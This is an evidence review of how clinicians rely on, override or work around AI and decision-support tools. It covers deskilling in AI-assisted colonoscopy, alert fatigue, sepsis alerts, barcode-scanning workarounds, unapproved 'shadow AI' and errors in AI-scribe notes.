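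Even if the decline is real, doctors may not have lost a skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They argue that this becomes unsafe if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or misleading. In the same exchange of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, which suggests they were waiting for its marks. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

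A Norwegian study published in June 2026 did not find a lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

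| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors (100–1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after using AI were detectably different from its results before. The figures for experienced doctors don't rule out a moderate fall, of up to about a quarter, in the odds of finding a polyp. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of additional practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a decline.

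The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI entirely. If so, the decline would come from a habit of relying on the tool that carries over into work without it.

That would be a problem for light users who, like Stanford's emergency doctors, decide case by case whether to use AI. They could be least attentive in the cases they handle alone, even though they use AI less than heavy users do.

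AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, although the study included only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year Japanese study in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while weaker ones did not. Existing skill may therefore affect whether someone learns from AI or just relies on it.

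### Do light users know what to look for?

Light users and non-users may miss errors because they don't know how the tool usually fails. In the Romanian hospital, 63% of non-users called insufficient training a barrier, compared with 34% of regular users, and non-users also scored lower on knowledge of AI. They worried about factual errors as often as regular users did, so they knew that AI makes mistakes but may not have known what kind to expect.

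Some errors can't be detected by reading the finished text alone. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which reviewers who didn't know who had written them rated the AI's summaries as highly overall as doctors', although the AI's contained more errors, mostly omissions. A reviewer who expects a chatbot to invent things may check such a summary for implausible statements and find none. To notice a missing diagnosis, they would have to compare the summary with the patient's record.

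A light user also has fewer chances to see the tool fail. Suppose that 5% of a tool's drafts contain a serious error and that users recognise every one they read. After 10 drafts, a user has about a 60% chance of having seen no serious errors. After 100, the chance is less than 1%. The light user may reasonably conclude that the tool is reliable. In the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, the researchers deliberately created this impression by making the first ten suggestions correct. But a heavy user reads 95 sound drafts for every five faulty ones, which may lead them to stop checking.

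Knowledge of the work may make up for limited knowledge of the tool. In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Expertise in the task made a larger difference. Sessions rated novice succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. However, everyone in this study was using the tool, and getting good results from an AI is different from spotting mistakes in a colleague's finished work.

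In Timișoara, 29 of 36 trainee doctors were regular AI users, but only 12 of 34 senior physicians were. A senior non-user who reads a trainee's AI-drafted referral letter probably knows more about medicine than the trainee but less about the tool. They may notice a dangerous dose at once, because it conflicts with what they know, but overlook a test result that the AI left out, because nothing in the letter points to it.

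An experiment could separate these effects by planting both kinds of error in AI drafts and giving the drafts to heavy users, light users and non-users with similar clinical experience. It should also record how often each person opened the patient's record. If light users opened it as often as heavy users but missed more of the tool's typical errors, learning about its faults would probably help them. If heavy users knew those faults but rarely opened the record, more knowledge probably wouldn't help. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI suggestions still misled doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI.

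## Why do clinicians in the same hospital respond differently to the same alerts?

Clinicians respond differently to the same alert partly because it is more useful to some than to others, and partly because the person who sees it is often not the person who made the decision. Hospital software logs most responses, so alerts provide far more data on differences between colleagues than surveys of AI users do. But the studies mostly count individual responses, and none compares teams whose members respond differently with teams whose members respond alike.

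Prescribing software checks a doctor's order against the patient's other medicines, recorded allergies, age and test results, and displays a warning if the order matches a rule in its database. For example, it may warn a doctor who orders ibuprofen for a patient already taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it or override the warning by continuing. Some alerts are pop-ups that block the screen until the doctor responds, while others are a line of text or an icon that the doctor can ignore.

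Overriding an alert may be the right decision. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs for years, or may plan extra blood tests. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Prescribers overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. Reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors working from guidelines and patients' charts, judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

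A hospital can't tell from the override rate alone whether its prescribers are careless. In one of the reviewed studies, clinicians treating outpatients overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Poly and colleagues list five studies that looked for adverse drug events, and all five found more after inappropriate overrides.

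Override rates can also be so high that they reveal little about anyone's judgement. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those about life-threatening reactions.

### Overload or habit

Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts after repeated exposure, especially when most of them are unhelpful. It could develop through cognitive overload or desensitisation. Overloaded clinicians may receive so many uninformative alerts that they lack the time or attention to pick out the useful ones. Desensitised clinicians may get so used to a particular alert that they stop noticing it, however useful it is. Removing unhelpful alerts should reduce overload, while changing an alert's appearance should counter desensitisation.

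Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested the two explanations against each other. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, on average. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient within a year. Such repeats are usually uninformative. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference.

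To see whether clinicians became desensitised to reminders, the researchers tracked acceptance of six new ones for at least six months. Acceptance started high and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine.

These results favour overload, but not decisively. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians, who already received thousands a year, may have become desensitised to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence for overload is also weakened because a clinician who ignores a reminder may see it again at the patient's next visit, so ignoring reminders could cause the repeats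 rather than the other way round.

Both processes probably occur. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some found it tiring to work out what alerts meant, while others recognised an alert by its title or colour and dismissed it without reading further. Making a mistake could break the habit, but one doctor said the complacency eventually came back.

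### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Ignoring alerts can be a sensible use of time. Let $p$ be the share of alerts that reveal a real problem the prescriber has not already considered, and $t$ the time it takes to check an alert properly. Let $B$ be the benefit of catching an average problem, measured as the minutes of other patient care that would do as much good. Checking every alert is worthwhile only if

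$$pB > t.$$

Suppose checking an alert takes one minute and catching a problem does as much good as 30 minutes of other care. If 10 of 100 alerts are useful, the prescriber spends 100 minutes checking and gains the equivalent of 300 minutes of care. If only 2 are useful, the same 100 minutes gain only 60, and the prescriber would do more good by ignoring the alerts and seeing another patient. The break-even point is about 3 useful alerts in 100.

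Rare but very serious problems can make it worthwhile to check alerts even when few are useful. Suppose 1 in 20 of these problems is so serious that catching it is worth 20 hours of other care. The average benefit of catching a problem then rises from 30 minutes to about 89, and checking 100 alerts is worthwhile even if only 2 are useful. A doctor who has seen such a case may check every alert, while a colleague who hasn't may ignore them. The junior doctors in Australia said that having missed something themselves affected how much attention they paid.

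The share of alerts that are useful, $p$, also differs between colleagues. A consultant who has already considered a drug interaction gains nothing from a warning about it, but the on-call doctor who takes over at night may not know about the risk.

Clinicians may also respond differently because they see different patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of these alerts, family and internal medicine clinicians 52%, and rheumatologists 57%. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and, based on the study's counts, about 4% for patients who had not. If emergency clinicians see fewer patients who have taken these drugs before, much of the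 gap between specialties may be due to their patients rather than their attitudes to alerts.

### Rank and exposure

*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that senior doctors in the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital overrode alerts less often than junior doctors. This contradicts a common assumption that senior doctors override more alerts because they already know the risks. Over 18 months, the software generated 102,887 medication alerts, each a line of text below the order that doctors could ignore without clicking anything. The table shows the results for residents (doctors training in a specialty), fellows (doctors doing further training) and faculty (senior doctors).

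| | Doctors | Alerts | Alerts per doctor | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 357 | 93,022 | 261 | 64.2% |
| Fellows | 154 | 8,174 | 53 | 61.1% |
| Faculty | 100 | 1,691 | 17 | 55.9% |

Yoo and colleagues still found a difference between residents and faculty after adjusting for specialty, patients' symptoms and severity, and the types of alert and drug. But a faculty member saw about one alert a month and a resident saw 14 or 15, so faculty may have overridden a smaller share because they were less tired of alerts. Rank mattered less than the reason for the visit. Doctors overrode 86% of alerts for patients with cuts and 49% for those with nausea or vomiting. Yoo and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate, so residents may have made no more mistakes than faculty.

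Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors at one hospital. Their override rates averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last 6 months of the study than in the first 12. After adjustment, the rise was 0.5 points larger among fellows and 0.2 points larger among trainees than among faculty. It was 3.3 points larger among doctors who received the most alerts than among those who received the fewest.

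The differences by rank are too small to explain much. Before adjustment, trainees' override rates had risen 0.9 points less than those of faculty. The published confidence intervals are very narrow, apparently because the analysis treated each of 2.7 million alerts as a separate observation, even though one doctor's responses tend to be alike. Individual doctors varied far more. Override rates rose more than 9.3 points for a quarter of them, and less than 1.5 points or not at all for another quarter. With so much variation, the gaps between ranks could easily be due to chance, but the gap by number of alerts probably is not.

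This rise could be due to desensitisation, which Ancker's study did not find. But the software was producing alerts more often by then, so overload could also explain it.

Professional training may also affect how people respond. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, after adjustment. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians accepted 0.2%, so both groups overrode more than 99%.

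### Who sees the alert and who decides

A clinician's response to an alert is hard to interpret if someone else made the decision. On a ward round, a senior doctor leads a team from patient to patient and decides on treatment, while a junior colleague often types the orders. Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues (2011) shadowed 46 doctors in 14 specialty teams for *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds* and found that senior doctors strongly influenced prescribing decisions but rarely used the ordering system.

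Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, observed 18 prescribers on three cardiac wards in a London hospital. The abstract reports 199 alerts and an override rate of 69%, but the results list 119 alerts, of which prescribers overrode 77 (65%). Prescribers overrode 80% of alerts on ward rounds and 51% at other times.

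On these ward rounds, senior doctors generally made the prescribing decisions, and junior doctors or nurse prescribers entered them into the computer. On one ward, the two consultants who led the rounds entered no prescriptions. A senior doctor could therefore make a decision that triggered a warning and never learn about the warning. But Bell and colleagues did not record who made the decision behind each alert, so they could not compare people who entered their own decisions with people who entered someone else's.

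Timing also contributed to the difference. One alert was a prompt to assess the patient's risk of blood clots, which junior doctors usually did in the afternoon. Prescribers overrode it 14 of 15 times on ward rounds, but 6 of 19 times otherwise. The other was a prompt to review an antibiotic, which teams normally did on the round. Prescribers overrode 76% of these alerts on rounds and 59% at other times, a difference that could be due to chance. When prescribers overrode alerts on ward rounds, they may therefore often have been postponing a task rather than rejecting the advice.

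Clinicians could also make alerts less useful to their colleagues. Some interviewees thought that prescribers routinely entered the current date as the antibiotic's review date, so whoever next opened the record saw a reminder for a review that was not due. The blood-clot alert reappeared with every medicine until someone completed the assessment or overrode the alert. One doctor forgot to select the override and so failed to prescribe a patient's potassium replacement.

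This arrangement resembles a mixed pair, because the junior colleague sees the software's warning and the senior makes the decision. For the warning to have any effect, the junior must interrupt the round and question the senior's choice. A more accurate alert would give the junior a better reason to speak up, but not the authority to change the treatment.

A more recent study suggests that clinicians' authority affects how they respond. *Impact of an electronic antibiotic time-out best practice alert on antibiotic use* (2025) analysed 400 alerts prompting prescribers at seven hospitals to reconsider a patient's antibiotic. Attending physicians, the senior doctors in charge of a patient's care, chose an option that changed the treatment 39.5% of the time. Residents and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, did so 7% to 13% of the time. Attendings asked for another reminder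 in 10 minutes 14.5% of the time, compared with 45% to 50% for the other two groups. The others may have been waiting for someone senior to decide. If so, hospitals would gain more by sending the alert to the attending than by training everyone else to respond to it.

### A sepsis alert that clinicians answered

Machine-learning alerts are based on risk estimates from software trained on past patients' records, rather than on fixed rules. This can make them more accurate, but clinicians may still ignore them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early.

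Clinicians responded much more often to TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers its use in five hospitals between 2018 and 2020. TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits, including 82% of the 9,805 in which the patient had sepsis. Each alert appeared as an icon beside the patient's name. A physician or advanced practice provider could open it to see the reasons for the alert and record whether the patient had sepsis. Nurses could screen an alert first and pass it on.

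Clinicians evaluated 53% of alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Among the evaluated alerts for patients who had sepsis according to a later analysis of the records, they confirmed 71% and dismissed the rest.

The 1,965 clinicians who entered at least one evaluation averaged about 14 each. Those in emergency departments were 22% more likely than others to evaluate an alert within three hours, and so were those who had recently evaluated another one. Clinicians were less likely to respond when their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. On evening and night shifts, they were more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient who had sepsis.

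Experience with the tool may make clinicians more willing to use it, which would widen the gap between regular and occasional users. But regular users may also be more willing because they liked the tool from the start. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 TREWS users at one hospital, who said that trust came from experience with the system and from endorsements by colleagues or department heads.

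The 89% figure also doesn't show differences within teams, because one evaluation was enough for an alert to count. If three clinicians share a patient and each independently responds to half of the alerts, 87.5% of the alerts will get a response from at least one of them, which is close to the TREWS result. Sharing responsibility is therefore an advantage, provided that clinicians don't respond less because they expect a colleague to respond.

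### Did responding quickly help patients?

Among patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.12 hours shorter when a clinician evaluated the alert within three hours, and 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician also confirmed sepsis within that time. In a related study of 6,877 patients with sepsis, summarised in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), confirming the TREWS alert within three hours was associated with a 3.3-percentage-point reduction in mortality after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

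These comparisons do not establish that responding to alerts caused the improvement, because clinicians chose which alerts to answer and confirm. Suppose some flagged patients have obvious sepsis and would get antibiotics in one hour without an alert, while the rest have unclear symptoms and would wait three hours. If clinicians confirm only the obvious cases, patients with confirmed alerts will get antibiotics two hours sooner than the others, even if the alerts have no effect.

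Clinicians tended to dismiss alerts for patients who lacked key symptoms. Henry and colleagues adjusted for recorded symptoms, age and severity of illness, but could not adjust for everything a clinician noticed at the bedside. Prompt responses may also be more common on well-staffed shifts, when patients receive better care in other ways. All the hospitals were using TREWS, so the study compared different responses to it rather than care with and without it. Two of the researchers and Johns Hopkins were entitled to revenue from the company that licensed the system.

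A randomised trial provides stronger evidence that sepsis alerts can speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reports that, at one centre in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. The trial does not show which clinicians accounted for the improvement.

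### Which colleagues find AI alerts useful?

Specialists may gain less from AI alerts than generalists do. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for hospitals across the United States about software that marked suspected bleeding in the brain. Among the 23 neuroradiologists, who specialise in such scans, 52.2% agreed that the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits, compared with 23.8% of the 42 other radiologists.

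This fits the earlier calculation, since a specialist should miss fewer findings that the AI could catch. Other radiologists more often said that false alarms made them second-guess themselves (38.1%, against 17.4% of neuroradiologists), and only they reported looking less carefully after the AI found nothing (4 of 42). Both differences could be due to chance. The survey also measured opinions rather than missed haemorrhages, and radiologists who read less carefully may not realise it.

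Only 2 of the 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, while 33 trusted it when it agreed. If they ignored the alerts they didn't trust, the software would rarely correct a mistake. But a radiologist can distrust an alert and still take a second look. In the German screening study, 204 cancer diagnoses followed alerts that radiologists accepted against their first judgement.

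Clinicians may accept a larger share of alerts when the alerts are more selective. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) describes a machine-learning system that produced alerts for only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions. Prescribers accepted 56.55% of its recommendations, but the override rate was still close to the lowest in the older review.

Alert fatigue explains only part of the variation between people. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026) surveyed nurses at one centre and found that those with more alert fatigue were more inclined to override AI alerts. However, the full statistical model, which also included moral distress, explained only about a third of the variation in their intentions. Fewer than one in five had received structured exposure to the tools, which means many nurses were predicting how they would behave with systems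 they hardly knew.

### From alerts to drafts

Generative AI often drafts work instead of interrupting it, which reverses the effect of inattention. A doctor who ignores a drug alert goes ahead with their own order, but one who signs an AI-drafted note without reading it adopts whatever the AI wrote. The same tired doctor could override almost every alert and accept almost every draft, so high override rates don't show that clinicians will be sceptical of generative AI. Permission requests in coding tools interrupt the user as alerts do, but the easiest response is to approve, as it is with drafts.

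Drafts also leave less evidence than alerts of how people check them. An alert log can record who saw a warning, when, and what they did next, but a doctor's signature on a note does not show whether they compared it with the patient's record. A doctor may leave a draft unedited because it was correct or because they did not read it.

The findings about authority seem more likely to apply to AI drafts, although none of these studies tested this. A trainee completing a consultant's AI-drafted discharge letter may notice a questionable dose but be unable to change it without asking the consultant, like the junior doctor typing on a ward round.

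## What happens to safety checks when some staff work around the system?

A safety check that depends on shared information gets weaker for the whole team if some staff don't supply that information. A workaround is an informal way of working that bypasses a step the system's designers meant to require, such as giving a drug first and recording it later. Workarounds are common in hospitals, and many are responses to faulty equipment or awkward procedures. The studies described here show what staff bypass and why, but none compares teams where only some people use workarounds with teams where everyone or no one does.

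A drug interaction check works only if both drugs are in the system, whereas two radiologists reading the same mammogram can each find a cancer without the other's help. If staff enter 90% of a ward's medicines and the missing ones are random, the software has both drugs on record for only 81% of dangerous pairs (0.9 × 0.9). If staff enter 70%, it has both for about half. Even a doctor who enters every order gets incomplete protection, because a colleague may have written the other drug on paper.

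A barcode scan checks the dose a nurse is about to give, whether or not colleagues scan theirs. But it also adds that dose to the record, which the next nurse uses to see what the patient has already had.

### One order, three people

Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia. The prescribing software compares the order with the patient's allergies and other medicines. A pharmacist reviews the dose and sends up a barcoded package. A nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband, and the system confirms that they match the order and records the dose. The table shows what the doctor, pharmacist and nurse each lose if one of them works around this process.

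| Who steps outside | What the doctor loses | What the pharmacist loses | What the nurse loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor gives the order aloud | Allergy and interaction warnings | The chance to review the order before the first dose | An order to scan against |
| The pharmacist sends a package without a readable barcode | A reliable record of which product the patient received | Confirmation that the right product reached the patient | The automatic check of drug and dose |
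| The nurse gives the dose without scanning and records it later | An up-to-date record when deciding on treatment | An up-to-date record when reviewing the next order | A warning if the drug or patient is wrong |

In each case, colleagues who followed the procedure lose some of their protection, often without knowing it.

### How nurses worked around barcode scanners

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied barcode scanning at five US hospitals, one in the Midwest and four on the East Coast, between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers, attended staff meetings, and took part in one hospital's formal review of what could go wrong. They also examined a month of scanning logs from the four East Coast hospitals, covering 307,698 doses.

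The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. In seven of them, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient's wristband. In one, they recorded a dose before the patient had taken it. The other seven involved unauthorised ways of carrying out a step. For example, nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on door frames and clipboards, or wore them on belt rings, so they could scan them without going to the bedside. Some scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package, which would miss a tablet of the wrong strength in the others. Others muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

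Two of the workarounds directly weakened the checks that colleagues make on one another. Hospitals often required a second nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, but some nurses confirmed them without looking, so the record showed two checks when only one had taken place. Some doctors had no training or login for the barcode system and did not routinely review which medicines their patients had received, so they could fail to stop a drug that a patient no longer needed. Here, unequal access weakened oversight even though the nurses were using the system.

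Koppel and colleagues linked the workarounds to 31 probable causes, many of them faults in equipment or workflow. Batteries died, wireless connections failed, and some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms. Wristbands got soaked or chewed. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan them. Other causes had more to do with people's beliefs, including too much confidence that the scanner would catch every mistake.

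Nurses overrode the scanning check for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient identifications. Based on the study's counts, about 60% of the patient overrides were due to a missing or unreadable wristband and 22% to equipment failures such as flat batteries. The reasons for medication overrides are less clear because, in 77% of them, nurses reported only that the barcode would not scan. The fault could have been in the label, the scanner or how the nurse used it.

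Override logs also miss many workarounds that observers can see. A nurse who scans a copied barcode on a clipboard leaves the same log entry as one who scans the patient's wristband. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports that observers who accompanied 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 medication administrations.

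The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when there were six or more patients per nurse, while nurses' experience made no detectable difference. This suggests that workload matters more than experience. However, some of the apparent effect of workload may be due to differences between the hospitals, since two averaged at least six patients per nurse, the other two averaged fewer, and each hospital had different software.

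Neither study measured harm to patients, although an earlier analysis of the Dutch data found that workarounds were associated with medication errors. At the four East Coast hospitals in the American study, alerts apparently led nurses to change what they were doing 23,828 times in a year, or nearly four times per 1,000 scans. In one month, nurses overrode the scanning step for roughly 32,000 doses. If those doses were as likely to be wrong as the scanned ones, scanning would have caught more than 100 mistakes that month, though nurses may have caught some of them by reading the label.

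### Paper, proxies and copied notes

In March 2018, an English hospital switched Ann Midson, a 75-year-old woman with incurable cancer, from dalteparin injections to apixaban tablets. Both drugs are anticoagulants. Staff stopped the dalteparin in the hospital's electronic prescribing system. But the day after she went home, her local pharmacy supplied more dalteparin on a repeat prescription ordered the week before, and she took both drugs. Health professionals dealt with her four more times without noticing the error. A hospice nurse discovered it on a home visit 15 days after discharge, and Midson died three days later.

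England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) investigated the case. Its report, *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems and safe discharge*, concludes that taking both drugs may have caused internal bleeding, but does not establish that it caused her death. The same mistake could have happened without an electronic system, and a well-configured one could have prevented it. HSIB found that hospital, general practice and pharmacy systems did not exchange information properly, and advised hospitals to minimise parallel use of paper and electronic systems. MDDUS's *Report highlights electronic prescribing risks* (2019) summarises HSIB's further concern that staff who switch between the two are more likely to miss crucial information.

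But putting everything in one electronic record does not remove the danger. The medical news site the limbic reports that a 68-year-old man in the Australian state of Victoria died in 2019 after staff accidentally gave him two anticoagulants. The coronial investigation attributed much of the failure to the prescribing part of the hospital's electronic record.

Staff often have good reasons for using paper. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a doctor describes writing keywords on paper during ward rounds, then sitting down to think before entering the information. Others used paper to keep eye contact with patients. A trainee doctor interviewed for *Assessing EHR use during hospital morning rounds* copied laboratory results by hand because writing helped the trainee process them. These habits may improve one person's thinking, but colleagues can't see a new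 observation in the system until someone enters it.

Staff also act on orders that colleagues have not entered in the system. *The impact of electronic prescribing systems on healthcare professionals' working practices*, a review of earlier research, describes nurses who gave medicines on a doctor's spoken or paper order when the doctor was too busy to prescribe electronically. The nurse might then call to remind the doctor to enter the prescription. By then the patient may already have had the drug, so an interaction warning would come too late to prevent the first dose.

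Having someone else enter the order for the doctor solves the timing problem, but the person who sees the warning may not be able to change the decision, as on ward rounds. Only two papers in the review covered workarounds, so there is little evidence on how often either kind of proxy ordering harms patients.

Copied notes can also mislead colleagues. Suppose a doctor records the wrong allergy and two colleagues copy it into their own notes. A later reader finds three notes that agree, although all three depend on one mistaken entry. Both colleagues used the shared system, but neither checked the allergy with the patient again. None of the studies described here measures how often this happens or how much harm it causes.

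### Two children's hospitals, two different results

A hospital can make care less safe by requiring everyone to use a system that slows urgent treatment. Two American children's hospitals reported very different death rates after introducing computerised order entry, in which doctors type their orders instead of writing them by hand.

*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) studied children transferred to Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh from other hospitals. In the 13 months before the hospital introduced computerized order entry, 2.8% of 1,394 children died. In the five months afterwards, 6.57% of 548 children died, or 36 children. At the earlier rate, about 15 would have died.

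The hospital had installed the system in six days. According to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005), the researchers' possible explanations for the increased mortality included delays in giving medicines. A nurse had to activate each order before it reached the pharmacy, so an urgent order that a doctor entered immediately could still have to wait until a nurse reached a computer.

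*Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in mortality in a Seattle children's intensive care unit during the 13 months after order entry began. The hospital had learned from the earlier rollout, so it used standard sets of orders to save time and encouraged doctors and nurses to talk face to face. It also let staff obtain emergency drugs outside the system as an approved procedure, which might otherwise have been a workaround.

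These differences might explain the results, but neither study shows that they do. Each compared a hospital with itself at an earlier time, so anything else that changed could have affected mortality. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, point to other changes that the Pittsburgh hospital made alongside order entry. The Pittsburgh study's five-month follow-up also could not cover every season. The Seattle study covered a 20-bed unit with about 1,100 admissions a year, so it could easily have missed a moderate change in deaths.

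The studies also covered different patients. The Pittsburgh study included only children transferred from other hospitals, while Del Beccaro and colleagues examined all admissions to one unit. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, seven experts describe the two studies as "almost non-comparable". Stanford Medicine (2010) reports that a third children's hospital later found fewer deaths after introducing order entry, but that too was a correlation. None of these studies compared staff who used the system with colleagues who bypassed it.

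### AI tools that the hospital has not approved

Staff can also work around a hospital's systems by using AI tools it hasn't approved, often called "shadow AI". Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed the doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for inpatients at one large American hospital (*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, 2026). Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in clinical work, although the hospital had not endorsed any tool, and 18 used none. Most users used it for no more than a quarter of the relevant work. If two respondents were paired at random to share a patient, there would be about a 45% chance that only one of them used AI.

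Colleagues would have had difficulty guessing who the users were, because use did not differ detectably by age, experience or profession. Many users also relied on the same tool, with 28 respondents using OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions from published research. By the same calculation, both members would use it in about a quarter of pairs. A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion could therefore get an answer from the same software twice and mistake it for independent agreement.

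*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 doctors who used some form of AI at work in late 2023 and early 2024. Some asked ChatGPT to suggest diagnoses for unusual cases or to turn complicated radiology reports into letters patients could understand. One had entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results after removing identifying details.

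Removing the patient's name helps protect privacy, but a chatbot outside the hospital's record system still has only the information the doctor enters. If the doctor leaves out a medicine, the chatbot can't warn about an interaction with it, just as the hospital's software can't check a drug that someone prescribed on paper. Unless the doctor records the exchange, colleagues can't see what the chatbot suggested or what information it lacked.

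Staff sometimes use AI that their employer has neither approved nor banned. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports that 25% of 1,005 British general practitioners used generative AI in their clinical work, mostly ChatGPT. Employers had neither encouraged nor discouraged it in 85% of cases, and 95% of the doctors had received no professional training in it. Reported use was higher among doctors whose employers had prohibited it, but there were only 35 of them, and some employers may have introduced a ban because staff were already using AI.

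A December 2025 survey of 518 American health care providers and administrators found that 17% had used unapproved AI tools and about one in ten had used them for direct patient care, according to EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows*. The survey's sponsor, Wolters Kluwer, sells an AI tool for clinicians, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to unapproved alternatives. These figures also depend on respondents' willingness to admit that they used unapproved tools.

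### Errors in AI-drafted notes

An approved AI tool can also put errors into the shared record if its users don't check the output. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a two-month trial of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. The 31 doctors who volunteered produced 7,545 notes with it, between 10 and 809 each, and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors.

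They found omissions in 18% of drafts, invented statements in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They rated an error in 19 drafts (5.3%) as potentially causing serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction that was not part of the plan, to start aspirin for ankle pain.

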